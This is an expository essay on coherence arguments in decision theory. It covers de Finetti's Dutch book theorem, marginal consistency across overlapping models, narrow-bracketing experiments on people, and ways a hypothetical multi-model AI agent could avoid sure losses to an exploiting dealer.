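The mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the general result in 1931. He imagined a bookmaker who sets a price for each of several bets and must buy or sell at that price, whichever the customer wants. In the version in *Coherence of countably many bets* (2013), the customer can demand any finite quantity of a finite number of bets. The prices are coherent if no such demand guarantees the bookmaker a loss. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they all come from a single probability function. *De Finetti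 for Mathematics Undergraduates* (Mundici, 2021) proves this with little more than high-school mathematics, and *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* (2023) covers bets with any bounded payoffs.

To apply the theorem to an agent with several models, take the states of their common refinement and assume there are finitely many. Suppose that ticket i pays aᵢ(w) in state w, and that the agent's price for it is qᵢ, in whichever model it uses to price that ticket. Then exactly one of these is true:

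- There is a probability p over the states that gives every price as an expected value: qᵢ = Σ_w p(w) aᵢ(w).
- There are quantities sᵢ, positive for tickets the agent buys and negative for tickets it sells, that lose money in every state w: Σᵢ sᵢ (aᵢ(w) − qᵢ) < 0.

It is easy to see that both can't be true. If p exists, the agent's average gain from any set of trades is

Σ_w p(w) Σᵢ sᵢ (aᵢ(w) − qᵢ) = Σᵢ sᵢ (Σ_w p(w) aᵢ(w) − qᵢ) = 0.

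An agent that lost in every state would have a negative average, so it can't be losing in every state.

We can show that one of them must be true by treating each state as a point whose coordinates are the tickets' payouts in that state. The weighted averages of these points fill a solid shape. If the list of prices is a point inside the shape or on its edge, the weights that produce it are the probability p. If it lies outside, a flat surface separates it from the shape, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the quantities to trade. At those quantities, the agent pays more than it can get back in any state.

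The delivery agent has priced two tickets that both pay $10 if the pump is on time. The possible payouts are (10, 10) and (0, 0), and their weighted averages form the line between those points, where the two coordinates are equal. The agent's prices, (6, 5), are off this line. The dealer arranged the trade at right angles to the line, which is to buy one ticket and sell the other.

The theorem applies to a list of prices, whether they came from one model or five. The list doesn't have to cover every event, so each model can price only the tickets it describes. Prices from separate models therefore avoid a sure loss exactly when one probability over the common refinement yields them all. If tickets pay in units of utility, the theorem also covers the agent's values. For instance, waiting for a late pump is a ticket whose payout depends on the cause of the delay, and the agent has given it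 two prices.

Financial economists rely on the same idea when they assume that nobody can make a riskless profit from price differences between markets, because investors would quickly exploit any difference and so remove it. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions* argues that de Finetti was the forerunner of arbitrage theory. An agent with two models is like a pair of markets that quote different prices for the same asset. But trading on a difference between markets moves their prices together, whereas the delivery agent's prices stay the same unless it learns from its losses.

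The theorem is simplest for finitely many states. With infinitely many, coherent prices may still allow a dealer to gain in every state, as long as the gains come arbitrarily close to zero. Savage's axioms similarly allow an agent to be indifferent between an act and another that dominates it.

### Three models that match on every shared event

Anyone who compared the agent's two prices for "on time" would have found the conflict. But models can conflict even when they give the same probability to every event they share.

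Suppose three suppliers, A, B and C, might each deliver on Monday. The agent has a separate model for each pair, because A and B compete for a driver, B and C for a loading bay, and A and C for a customs officer. In every model, each supplier has a 0.5 probability of delivering. The probability that exactly one of the two delivers is 0.8, the probability that both do is 0.1, and the probability that neither does is 0.1. Each model is coherent, and any two models share one supplier and give it the same probability.

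A dealer now offers three tickets, one for each pair of suppliers. Each ticket pays $1 if exactly one supplier in its pair delivers, so the agent values each at $0.80 and pays $2.40 for all three. But two of the three suppliers must either both deliver or both fail to, so at most two tickets can win.

| What happens | A–B ticket | B–C ticket | A–C ticket | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
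| All deliver, or none does | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$2.40 |
| A differs from the other two | $1 | $0 | $1 | −$0.40 |
| B differs from the other two | $1 | $1 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| C differs from the other two | $0 | $1 | $1 | −$0.40 |

The agent loses at least 40 cents whatever happens, even though each ticket had only one price. By de Finetti's theorem, no single probability distribution can fit all three models. The table shows that the probabilities of the three differences can't add up to more than 2, but the agent's add up to 2.4.

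De Finetti also showed which prices an agent can add to a coherent list while keeping it coherent. In Mundici's version of the result, the probabilities that a new event could have, given those already fixed, form an interval. If the agent keeps its model of A and B and its model of B and C, the probability that exactly one of A and C delivers can be anything from 0 to 0.4, but the agent's figure is 0.8. The agent couldn't have found the error by examining the third model alone or by comparing it with just one of the others, because any two of the three models are consistent with each other.

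Mathematicians call this the marginal problem, which is to decide whether probabilities for several overlapping groups of events can all come from one joint distribution over all the events. In *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, Vorob'ev (1962) called two probability measures consistent if they give the same value to every event they share. He proved that consistency guarantees a joint distribution when the pattern of overlap is "regular", which roughly means that one can take it apart piece by piece until nothing is left. A chain, with one model for A and B and another for B and C, is regular. Adding a model for A and C closes the chain into a ring, which is not regular. Models in a ring may still have a joint distribution, as these would if each pair differed with probability 0.6, but agreeing on shared events no longer guarantees it. Similarly, in Borhani and Green's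 result about evidence, local consistency was enough when the pieces formed a tree.

An agent with many narrow models is likely to have many such rings. To be sure that its models agree, it may have to consider all of them together, and 50 yes-or-no events can combine into more than a quadrillion states.

### What the loss reveals

The agent may never meet a dealer who knows its models and sets out to exploit them. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who put forward the betting argument in 1926, complained mainly that someone whose beliefs broke the laws of probability would choose differently when the same options were presented differently, which he thought absurd. He added only in passing that a cunning bettor could take this person's money.

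Skyrms develops this reading in *Coherence*, treating the bettor as a dramatic device and the loss as a symptom of inconsistent values. In his example, one contract pays a pound of gold if the horse Stewball wins, and another pays the same if Molly wins. A bookie values each contract at one ounce, but would give four ounces for a contract that pays a pound if either horse wins. A customer with two ounces can buy the separate contracts, sell the bookie the combined one for four ounces, and use the proceeds to do the same thing twice. The bookie's error is to value the same arrangement at both two ounces and four. Skyrms points out that if the only customer made these trades in reverse, the bookie would get richer, but would still have two values for one arrangement.

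Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, uses the term "divided-mind inconsistency" for the error of giving the same thing two different evaluations at the same time, when both guide choices. He regards this as a flaw in the agent's judgments and doubts that anyone could find a more basic principle to justify that claim. He doesn't say that the flaw is always serious, since the inconsistency may be small, the situation may be complicated, or something else may matter more.

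The delivery agent fits this description well, since it values one ticket at both $6 and $5 at the same time. It keeps both models, so at any moment it would pay $6 for the ticket if asked one way and accept $5 for it if asked another. If it had given up its coarse model for good once it thought of the causes, it would merely have changed its mind, and the dealer could not have repeated the trick.

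The agent with three suppliers fits less well. It has a price for each ticket but none for the bundle, because none of its models includes all three suppliers. Its judgments conflict only if it values the bundle at the sum of the separate prices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Susan Vineberg objected that people can violate the laws of probability without evaluating anything twice. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may reasonably be less than certain of it. That person could lose a bet against a mathematical truth without having a divided mind.

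Ramsey's reading makes the argument a stronger criticism of the agent, because the agent's judgments conflict whether or not a dealer exists. But it also makes the argument a weaker prediction about AI, because two prices that nobody trades on may never cause a loss. A defender could answer that capable systems will also remove inconsistencies that cause no loss, but this is a new premise and needs its own evidence. The defender could instead look for losses that arise without a dealer, when an agent's separate decisions combine badly.

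### Schick's objection

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that the betting argument assumes the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. Armendt illustrates the objection with a man who has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would rather take a cab for $6. He will risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, because if he loses he can still take the bus. He will accept the same bet on a five for the same reason. But he won't accept both, because if he lost both he would have to walk.

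Risk aversion has the same effect. The bettor in Ellsberg's example would sell a ticket on red from the first urn for $45, and a ticket on black for the same price. A dealer who could buy both at those prices would pay $90 for a certain $100. But the bettor's choices about that urn fit expected utility theory. If he held both tickets, he wouldn't sell them for $90, because he would see that together they are worth $100. By the betting argument, then, even some expected-utility maximizers are irrational when the bets are in dollars and the stakes are large.

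Skyrms replies that the payoffs of bets should be in utility. He distinguishes two ways of combining bets. The physical aggregate gives the agent the prizes of both bets, which may be worth more together than apart if they are a sow and a boar. The mathematical aggregate has, by definition, a utility in each state equal to the sum of the two bets' utilities. The argument needs only the mathematical aggregate. Skyrms thinks that using the sow and boar against the argument is a little like saying that arithmetic is wrong because a quart of water and a quart of alcohol don't make two quarts of liquid. This is a good defense of the laws of probability, but it is less useful for showing that an agent will actually lose something, since a dealer has to trade in real goods and may be unable to supply the mathematical aggregate.

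For actual losses, Armendt's reply is more helpful. He argues that a man who dislikes the combined risk of two bets should, for the same reason, dislike doubling a single bet. The man is then objecting to the assumption that he would accept the same odds at any stake. We can drop that assumption and consider only the range of stakes over which his odds stay the same. The man with the bus fare could bet ten cents on each number and still ride home if he lost both. In general, small gains and losses change an agent's situation so little that the value of several together is very close to the sum of their separate values.

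Armendt admits that this doesn't deal with every case. Some people pay more for one broad insurance policy than they would for two narrow ones covering the same risks, so they value the combination at more than the sum of its parts. He thinks such cases are too unusual to undermine the argument. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* similarly treats additivity as a plausible assumption.

Schick's objection hardly affects the delivery trades, because the agent buys a ticket and sells it back. It never holds a combination of bets, and it ends up where it started, minus a dollar. The objection has more force against the trades on the three suppliers, where the agent holds three tickets at once. The dealer can answer it by dividing the stakes by ten, but then he is sure of winning only four cents a round. He needs many rounds, and the agent has to think each one worth the trouble. Ramsey noticed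 that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", which software that places thousands of orders a day might not share.

### What else the loss depends on

Small stakes are not the only assumption behind these trades. The argument also assumes that:

- the agent will buy or sell at the fair price in whichever model it is using;
- the same facts settle the bets in every model, and the prizes are worth the same to the agent whatever those facts turn out to be;
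- someone can choose which model the agent uses for each trade.

An agent need not trade at its fair price. It could refuse to bet or insist on a margin. With a margin of 50 cents, the delivery agent would pay at most $5.50 for the ticket in its coarse model and accept no less than $5.50 in its fine model, so the dealer would gain nothing. The agent could also take account of its earlier trades or foresee its later ones. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show irrationality. Here the dealer knows no more about the pump itself than the agent does, but he also knows that the agent is about to switch models. If the agent knew this too, it might not pay $6 for a ticket it would soon sell for $5.

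The loss is certain only if the same facts settle both bets. If "on time" means by Friday evening in the coarse model and by Friday noon in the fine one, the two tickets are different, and the first may well be worth a dollar more.

The prizes matter too, because a dealer's sure profit is not always a sure loss for the agent. Savage's Jones gives a dry summer a probability of 0.5 and values a convertible at 9 in a dry summer and 3 in a wet one. Suppose that cash has the same value to him in any weather and that a dealer can get convertibles for 6. The dealer sells Jones a convertible for 4.5, to be delivered only if the summer is dry. He also pays Jones 3 for a promise of 6 in cash if it is dry. Both prices are fair to Jones. The dealer keeps 1.5 whatever the weather, because in a dry summer the 6 he collects pays for the car. Jones loses 1.5 in a wet summer but gains 1.5 in a dry one, when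 he pays a further 6 and gets a car worth 9 to him.

The last assumption is the most demanding, because to be sure of a profit, the dealer must ensure that the agent uses its coarse model when it buys and its fine model when it sells. If the delivery agent used the fine model to buy the ticket and the coarse model to sell it, it would pay $5, receive $6 and gain a dollar. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a "Czech book", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with incoherent beliefs are open to these as well as to Dutch books. If a coin toss decided which model to use for each trade, the agent would lose a dollar a quarter of the time, gain a dollar a quarter of the time and otherwise break even, so its average loss would be zero.

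That may not be hard if the dealer decides how to word the offer. In the delivery example, he only had to mention three causes of delay. The trades on the three suppliers require less of him, since he only has to offer the three tickets for sale. Each ticket involves a pair of suppliers that only one model covers, so the agent will use that model without prompting.

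## Evidence from people who decide one problem at a time

The dealers in these examples know the agent's models and choose their offers to exploit them. But an agent can also lose money without a dealer if it faces two decisions at once and makes each as if the other didn't exist. Economists call this narrow bracketing. The agent uses a separate model for each decision, and each model leaves out the other decisions. A broad bracketer compares the combined results of all the choices it could make. Most of the evidence about losses from narrow bracketing comes from experiments on people.

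### Tversky and Kahneman's two decisions

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 students to imagine facing two decisions at the same time, and to read both before answering. In the first, they chose between:

- A: a sure gain of $240
- B: a 25 percent chance to gain $1,000, and a 75 percent chance to gain nothing

In the second, they chose between:

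- C: a sure loss of $750
- D: a 75 percent chance to lose $1,000, and a 25 percent chance to lose nothing

Most of the students avoided risk when they stood to gain and accepted it when they stood to lose: 84 percent chose A and 87 percent chose D. Overall, 73 percent chose both A and D, and only 3 percent chose both B and C. But the two results add up:

| Pair | 25 percent chance | 75 percent chance |
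|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

The least popular pair, B and C, is the most popular pair with $10 added to each result. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

An agent can make both popular choices and maximize expected utility each time, using the same utility function in both models. Suppose the utility of a gain is its square root, and the utility of a loss is minus the square root of the amount lost. Then A has a utility of 15.5 and B has an expected utility of 0.25 × 31.6 = 7.9, so the agent takes A. C has a utility of −27.4 and D has an expected utility of 0.75 × −31.6 = −23.7, so it takes D.

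However, no utility function for the agent's total winnings could justify both choices. The agent prefers A to B and D to C, whatever happens in the other decision. It should therefore prefer A and D to A and C, and A and C to B and C. That means it should prefer A and D to B and C, even though B and C is the same gamble plus $10. If the agent cares only about its total, its models fail the second condition for agreement, because it valued "a gain of $240" without averaging over the possible totals. For someone who also chooses D, those totals are a gain of $240 and a loss of $760.

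The popular pair, A and D, isn't quite a Dutch book, because it doesn't always do worse than B and C. It would always do $10 worse if one draw settled both gambles, so that B paid out exactly when D cost nothing. With separate draws, B may fail to pay when D costs nothing, and then A and D gains $240 while B and C loses $750. But B and C *stochastically dominates* A and D, which means that for any amount of money, it is at least as likely to leave the agent with that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. Anyone who wants more money and cares only about the chances of ending up with each amount therefore has a reason to choose B and C.

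To test whether people would think harder when playing for money, Tversky and Kahneman repeated the experiment with 126 participants, dividing the amounts by 50 and letting one in ten play for real. Sixty percent still chose the dominated pair. The experimenters had designed the gambles to produce this result, but the participants could see both decisions and only had to add them up. The experimenters didn't trade against them or get them to switch models between offers.

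### Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) proved that a narrow bracketer whose absolute risk aversion is not constant will choose a stochastically dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions, each with two options. The result therefore applies to people with almost any attitude to risk, not only those who are cautious about gains and reckless about losses.

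A gamble's *risk premium* is its average payout minus the sure payment that the agent likes exactly as much as the gamble. This is the amount the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. Absolute risk aversion is constant if adding the same sum to every prize in a gamble never changes the risk premium.

The square-root agent doesn't meet this condition. It values an even chance of $0 or $16 at $4, because √4 = 2 is the average of √0 and √16. The average payout is $8, so the risk premium is $4. Adding $9 to both prizes makes them $9 and $25. The agent values this new gamble at $16, because √16 = 4 is the average of √9 and √25. The average payout is now $17, so the risk premium has fallen to $1.

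Offer the agent these two decisions together:

1. $5 for sure, or an even chance of $0 or $16.
2. $15 for sure, or an even chance of $9 or $25.

Suppose a risk-averse agent makes two choices separately. The first is between $5 and an even chance of $0 or $16, and it takes the $5 because the gamble is worth only $4 to it. The second is between $15 and an even chance of $9 or $25, and it takes the gamble, which is worth $16 to it. Together, these choices give it an even chance of $14 or $30. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $15 or $31, which is $1 more either way. The agent gave up $3 on average to avoid risk in the first choice, then accepted the same risk in the second, where avoiding it would have cost only $2 on average.

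The same proof works for any gamble whose risk premium changes when the prizes all rise by the same amount. It sets each sure payment just above or just below the agent's value for the gamble, so that the agent takes the sure payment only where the premium is larger. The loss can then be made arbitrarily close to the difference between the two premiums, which is $3 here. The proof assumes only that the agent can compare all gambles, prefers more money to less, and, for each gamble, has some sure payment it likes equally well. It therefore covers expected-utility maximizers and many other agents.

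The exception has a simple explanation. Apart from agents who care only about average payouts, the expected-utility maximizers with constant absolute risk aversion have utilities of the form u(x) = −e^(−rx), up to a change of scale. If such an agent also receives an amount w from another decision, then

u(x + w) = e^(−rw) × u(x).

When r is positive, the other decision multiplies every utility by the same positive number, which never changes a choice. This also holds when w is uncertain but independent of x. A model that leaves out the other decision therefore leads to the same choice as one that includes it. Economists generally don't think this kind of utility describes people best, although Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that estimates of risk attitudes depend on what one assumes about bracketing.

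The exception also covers only independent decisions. If the same facts settle several bets, a narrow bracketer can choose a dominated combination unless it is risk-neutral. The bettor in Ellsberg's example is in this position if he considers each ticket sale separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker treat this as a restatement of de Finetti's theorem and regard their own result as a significant extension, because most of the risks a person faces are largely unrelated.

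They also show that a small amount of narrow bracketing is enough. Suppose an agent scores its choices by

k × (expected utility of the total) + (1 − k) × (sum of the expected utilities of the separate results).

Even an agent that nearly always considers its decisions together (k = 0.99) will choose a dominated combination for some pair of independent decisions, as long as its utility function doesn't have constant absolute risk aversion.

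The theorem doesn't establish how often an agent will meet such a pair, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they haven't studied whether such pairs are likely to arise naturally. But they note that one such pair among many decisions is enough to make the agent's combined choices dominated. An agent that places thousands of orders a day has many chances to meet one.

### Whether a narrow bracketer is incoherent

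A defender of narrow bracketing could say that the agent in these examples is coherent after all. Vorjohann (2023), in *Reference-dependent choice bracketing*, makes this idea precise. In her model, a narrow bracketer values the result of each decision as if every other decision had a familiar result, called the reference point, and then adds up the values. This sum is an expected utility for lists of results, such as "$240 from the first decision and −$1,000 from the second", so the agent maximizes expected utility if outcomes are recorded as lists.

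This doesn't justify the students' choices. Someone who cares only about money has no reason to distinguish between gaining $240 on one problem while losing $1,000 on another, and losing $760. Gustafsson's rule for when outcomes count as the same would not distinguish them either. The agent's choices fit a utility function, but that function doesn't match what the agent wants. Vorjohann models this mismatch by giving the agent two sets of preferences, a broad set that represents what it wants and a narrow set that determines what it does.

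In her main example, which doesn't involve gambling, an expectant parent must decide how much to work in each of the baby's first two years. Experience in the first year makes work in the second more rewarding. Suppose the parent is used to splitting hours evenly between the years, but a 40/60 split would now be best. A parent who considers each year separately will choose a more lopsided split.

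*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (Zhang 2021) describes the same behavior differently. Its narrow bracketer replaces each risk with the sure amount it likes equally well, then evaluates the two amounts together. The agent satisfies the independence axiom for one risk as long as the other stays fixed, but can violate it when both vary. Whether a narrow bracketer counts as an expected-utility maximizer therefore depends partly on how the outcomes are described, and its choices can cost it money either way. Rabin and Weizsäcker draw a similar lesson from their results, citing the economist Peter Wakker's observation that satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms choice by choice doesn't guarantee the rationality people usually associate with expected utility theory.

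### How often people bracket narrowly

Rabin and Weizsäcker also gave Tversky and Kahneman's decisions to 190 people, mostly students, in a laboratory at University College London, assigning each person to one version. In the version with real money, the amounts were £2.40, £10 and £7.50. Participants knew a day in advance that they would receive £22 for attending, which was meant to make any losses feel like losses of their own money. Of those who played for real money, 28 percent chose the dominated pair, compared with 34 percent of those who answered hypothetically, a difference that could be due to chance. When the hypothetical amounts were 100 times larger, 54 percent chose it.

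They then asked a representative sample of Americans about hypothetical gambles, including two new pairs of choices that they also presented in combined form. In the first pair, one choice was whether to accept an even chance of winning $600 or losing $500, and the other was between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The second pair used less convenient amounts, such as $850 and $1,550.

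| Decisions | Chose the dominated pair when shown separately | Chose it when shown combined |
|---|---|---|
| Original, students, real money | 28% | 0% |
| Original, survey | 66% | 6% |
| First new pair, survey | 50% | 29% |
| Second new pair, survey | 40% | 3% |

In three of the four rows, doing the addition for people almost removed the mistake, which is good evidence that bracketing caused it. But in the first new pair, more than a quarter of the respondents chose the worse gamble even when they saw both side by side, so some dominated choices evidently have causes other than bracketing. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this result.

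They estimated from the survey that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 percent of these decisions. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk. A simpler comparison doesn't need that assumption. It uses two groups of respondents who faced the same possible combinations of gambles, but with the decisions grouped differently. In that comparison, broad bracketers who preferred more money to less could have made at most 33 percent of the choices, even if attitudes to risk varied without limit. People who answered all three of the survey's mathematics questions correctly had a 9 percent lower rate of dominated choices, but the difference was not statistically significant.

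We can learn more from these experiments about the population than about any one person. Ellis and Freeman (2023), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, tested individuals by having them divide budgets between two goods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shopper has $10 to spend in each of two shops. In the first, apples and pears both cost $1. In the second, apples cost $1 but pears cost 50 cents. A narrow bracketer who spends half the budget on each fruit in both shops gets 10 apples and 15 pears. A broad bracketer buys only apples in the first shop and only pears in the second, and gets 10 apples and 20 pears. Like Alice with her apples and oranges, the narrow bracketer ends up with less of one fruit and no more of the other, and his loss is certain because the choices involve no risk.

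Ellis and Freeman tested whether each person's choices fit a consistent ranking of options under narrow bracketing, which treats each part of a decision separately, and under broad bracketing, which considers only the totals. The decisions involved investments, purchases with known payoffs, and divisions of money between two strangers. In one part of a decision about strangers, the people classed as narrow bracketers divided $16 almost equally, giving $7.75 and $8.25 on average. The broad bracketers gave $14 and $2. In the other part, they gave the same two strangers nothing and $12, so each stranger received $14 in total.

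Across the three experiments, the 2023 version of the paper classed 68 to 78 percent of people as narrow bracketers, 6 to 13 percent as broad, and 3 to 9 percent as something in between. The *American Economic Review* published the article in 2024. These classifications allow for some errors. Only 40 to 43 percent of people fit narrow bracketing exactly, and 0 to 15 percent fit broad bracketing exactly. In the shopping experiment, narrow bracketers earned $1.34 less on average than broad bracketers from the two-part decisions.

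Some people bracket narrowly even after looking at both parts. In online follow-ups, Ellis and Freeman encouraged people to examine both parts. More people did, but broad bracketing hardly increased. In one version, about a quarter of the narrow bracketers had seen enough to bracket broadly. So to bracket broadly, an agent has to combine the relevant information as well as have it.

Some choices that look like narrow bracketing can be reasonable. If people care about good and bad news as it arrives, it may make sense for them to treat gambles that finish at different times separately. This defense doesn't apply to Rabin and Weizsäcker's gambles, which all finished at the same time. Tversky and Kahneman also accepted that using the first description of a problem that comes to mind can be sensible when looking for others takes effort. But they thought effort alone didn't explain the detailed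 pattern of people's choices.

### Prediction markets

If conflicts between models cost money, competition might remove them. People who made fewer mistakes would grow richer, and their trades would correct the prices set by everyone else. Prediction markets are a good place to test this. Traders there buy and sell tickets that pay out if an event happens, so a ticket's price can serve as the market's probability for that event.

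In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) examined whether these probabilities depend on how a market groups the possible results. Earlier studies of individuals had found that when people see a list of N possibilities, the probability they give each one shifts toward 1/N. With two possibilities, each probability moves toward one half. If the second possibility is split into three, the list has four, so each probability moves toward a quarter and the total for the three new possibilities moves toward three quarters. The delivery agent's beliefs about lateness follow this pattern. The effect on individuals seems real but may be smaller than psychologists first thought. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several of the original tests with 603 Americans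 and described the replication as mostly successful, with weaker effects.

Sonnemann and colleagues found the same bias in market prices. It appeared clearly in a two-hour laboratory market and in a several-week field experiment on professional basketball and the soccer World Cup. They also found evidence consistent with it in two existing markets, one for bets on economic statistics and one for bets on horse races. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the traders included well-informed people at major financial institutions, and the racing data covered nine years. Sonnemann and colleagues acknowledge that a special explanation might account for any one of the four results, but argue that no rival theory explains them all.

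These results are evidence against the idea that competition quickly removes every conflict of this kind, but they are weaker evidence about markets where traders can see the conflict. If one market sells a single ticket on lateness for 40 cents and another buys the three separate tickets for 50 cents in total, people who can trade in both will soon bring the prices together. If a market offers only the three tickets, a trader who thinks they are too expensive can sell them, but will lose money if the pump arrives late. In a horse race, nobody can bet on the same race with a different number of runners. Competition is therefore better at removing a conflict between two current prices for the same payout than one between the current price and the price a different list would have produced.

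Selection also depends on the size of the losses. A firm that gives up $10 on a $1,000 gamble may outlast a rival that spends $20 working out how to avoid the loss. But losses can be larger. From the risk attitudes in their survey, Rabin and Weizsäcker calculated that a typical respondent could lose about $183 in a single pair of decisions with results between −$1,550 and $2,500. A competitor who repeatedly lost that much would have good reason to change.

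### From people to AI systems

Rabin and Weizsäcker's theorem applies to machines as well as people, because it doesn't depend on how an agent reaches its decisions. An AI system that bracketed narrowly and had the risk preferences the theorem covers would choose a dominated combination in some pair of decisions. The experiments don't show whether AI systems will bracket narrowly. The 89 percent figure describes how Americans answered a survey, and a program that adds up results before choosing would avoid the dominated combination in Tversky and Kahneman's pair.

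But two decisions with two options each have only four combinations, while thirty such decisions have more than a billion. Tversky and Kahneman thought that practical problems, such as choosing investments, would be too complicated for people to combine without computers. A computer can combine many more decisions than a person can, but it may also face many more. Zhang cites a proof by the economist Modibo Camara that ties tractable choice to a form of narrow bracketing. The human evidence also doesn't show how much narrow bracketing comes from limits that any agent would face and how much comes from habits peculiar to people, so direct bracketing tests on language models would be more informative about AI than further surveys of people.

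## How an agent with several models could avoid exploitation

The dealer could exploit the delivery agent because the agent priced each ticket in isolation, traded at the price it considered fair and ignored its earlier trades, and because the dealer had found the conflict between its models. Changing any one of these conditions might protect the agent. If the only protection is to bring the models into agreement, the coherence argument still holds, because an agent that avoids needless losses will end up with one set of probabilities and utilities. If other protections work, an agent can avoid needless losses without being an expected-utility maximizer.

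### Joint models for overlapping offers

The most direct defense is to build a joint model whenever two offers depend on the same facts. Before paying $6 for the ticket that pays out if the pump arrives on time, the delivery agent could check whether any of its other models describes the delivery. It would find its model of the fine, settle on one probability that the pump arrives on time, and use that probability for every trade. If it settled on 0.5, it would pay at most $5 for the ticket and wouldn't sell it back to the dealer for less than $5.

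The agent with three suppliers has to change at least one of its probabilities, because no joint model can preserve all three. It could keep its A–B and B–C models and assume that A and C are independent given B's result. A and C then differ when one of them matches B and the other doesn't, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the agent would pay 32 cents for the A–C ticket instead of 80. Or it could trust all three models equally and lower each probability from 0.8 to two thirds. In both cases its prices come from one distribution, so by de Finetti's theorem the dealer can't make a sure profit. If the agent has already paid 80 cents each for the A–B and B–C tickets, it only has to build the joint model before buying the third.

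But the agent must notice that the offers overlap. If it handles a thousand offers a day, there are 499,500 pairs to compare. Comparing pairs wouldn't reveal the problem with the three suppliers, since any two of those models are consistent with each other. The agent would have to compare groups of three, and there are more than 166 million of them. Descriptions can also hide an overlap. A bet on whether a truck reaches a depot by noon may depend on the same facts as a bet on the pump, but the agent can't tell unless it knows that the pump is on the truck.

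Relying on this defense also means conceding the main point of the coherence argument, because the agent has one set of probabilities wherever it builds a joint model. This coherence is local, but it tends to spread. Suppose the agent uses its joint model to sell an A–C ticket for 32 cents, and then discards the model. An hour later a dealer offers it an A–C ticket alone, so it goes back to its old model of A and C and buys the ticket for 80 cents, losing 48 cents overall. To be safe, it has to keep the joint model and use it for later offers, so each conflict it finds leaves more of its models in agreement.

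### Gaps between buying and selling prices

An agent can also decline trades that look only slightly favorable. Suppose it subtracts a margin m from its fair price when it buys and adds m when it sells. The dealer's profit on the delivery ticket is then at most

(6 − m) − (5 + m) = 1 − 2m,

which is zero at the 50-cent margin mentioned earlier. In each model, the gap between buying and selling prices must therefore be a dollar, the same as the difference between the two fair prices. The agent with three suppliers pays 3 × (0.80 − m) for tickets that return at most $2, so its margin must be at least 13⅓ cents.

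With that margin, it pays about 67 cents a ticket. This matches the joint distribution in which each pair differs with probability two thirds. Similarly, the delivery agent's $5.50 is the fair price if "on time" has probability 0.55. De Finetti's theorem extends to agents with separate buying and selling prices. With finitely many states, a dealer can't make a sure profit if and only if some probability distribution gives every ticket an expected payout between the agent's buying and selling prices for it. This distribution has to exist, but the agent doesn't have to use it or know about it. Margins therefore replace exact agreement with approximate agreement.

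They also cost money. Suppose the coarse model is right and the pump is on time with probability 0.6. Buying the ticket for $5.75 would then gain the agent 25 cents on average, but the agent won't pay more than $5.50. Four such refusals cost as much on average as one round of the dealer's trades, so the margin isn't worth having if honest offers like this are more than four times as common as the dealer's rounds.

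The agent can lose more when refusing a trade means keeping a bad position. Suppose it has cancelled its order for the late pump, which is worth 38 to it. Reinstating the order would add 2 in the coarse model and subtract 3 in the fine model. These figures differ by 5, so the agent needs a margin of 2.5 to block the dealer's cycle. It then refuses to reinstate the order even for free, and misses out on a gain of 2 if the coarse model is right.

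John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, mention a gap of this kind in *Why Not Subagents?*, where it stops an indifferent agent from trading. They treat the gap as a harmless simplification, which is reasonable when it is tiny. But a gap that has to cover a conflict between models may be large, and the agent can't tell how large without knowing how much its models disagree. If it knew how much they disagree, it could correct the models instead of relying on a gap.

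### Letting past choices limit later ones

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a policy for agents whose preferences have gaps. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, and adding or subtracting $1,000 of salary doesn't settle it. She gives up Lisbon for Oslo, then gives up Oslo for the Lisbon job at $1,000 less. Neither exchange went against her preferences, but she ends up worse off than when she started. Under Thornley's policy, an agent that has turned down an option never later chooses anything it considers strictly worse than that option. She has turned down Lisbon at full salary, so she can't take it at a lower salary and stays with Oslo.

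Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what it will be offered. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C, of which it prefers B. The policy rules out B only if the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent then also prefers A to C. But an agent that foresaw a choice between two options worse than A would have kept A, so it would never face this choice.

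Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent meets his weaker standard if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and his stronger standard if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences leave it free to choose. The woman with two jobs meets only the weaker standard unless she adopts a policy. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent considers the plans that are acceptable now and chooses any that wasn't strictly worse than another of them at an earlier stage. An agent that follows this rule meets the stronger standard, even when chance events affect its options. The rule also guarantees this for an agent that reasons backward from its last decision, whereas the ordinary rule for incomplete preferences doesn't.

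Neither result applies directly to the delivery agent. Petersen assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The delivery agent prefers waiting to cancelling in one model and cancelling to waiting in the other, so its preferences conflict rather than being incomplete.

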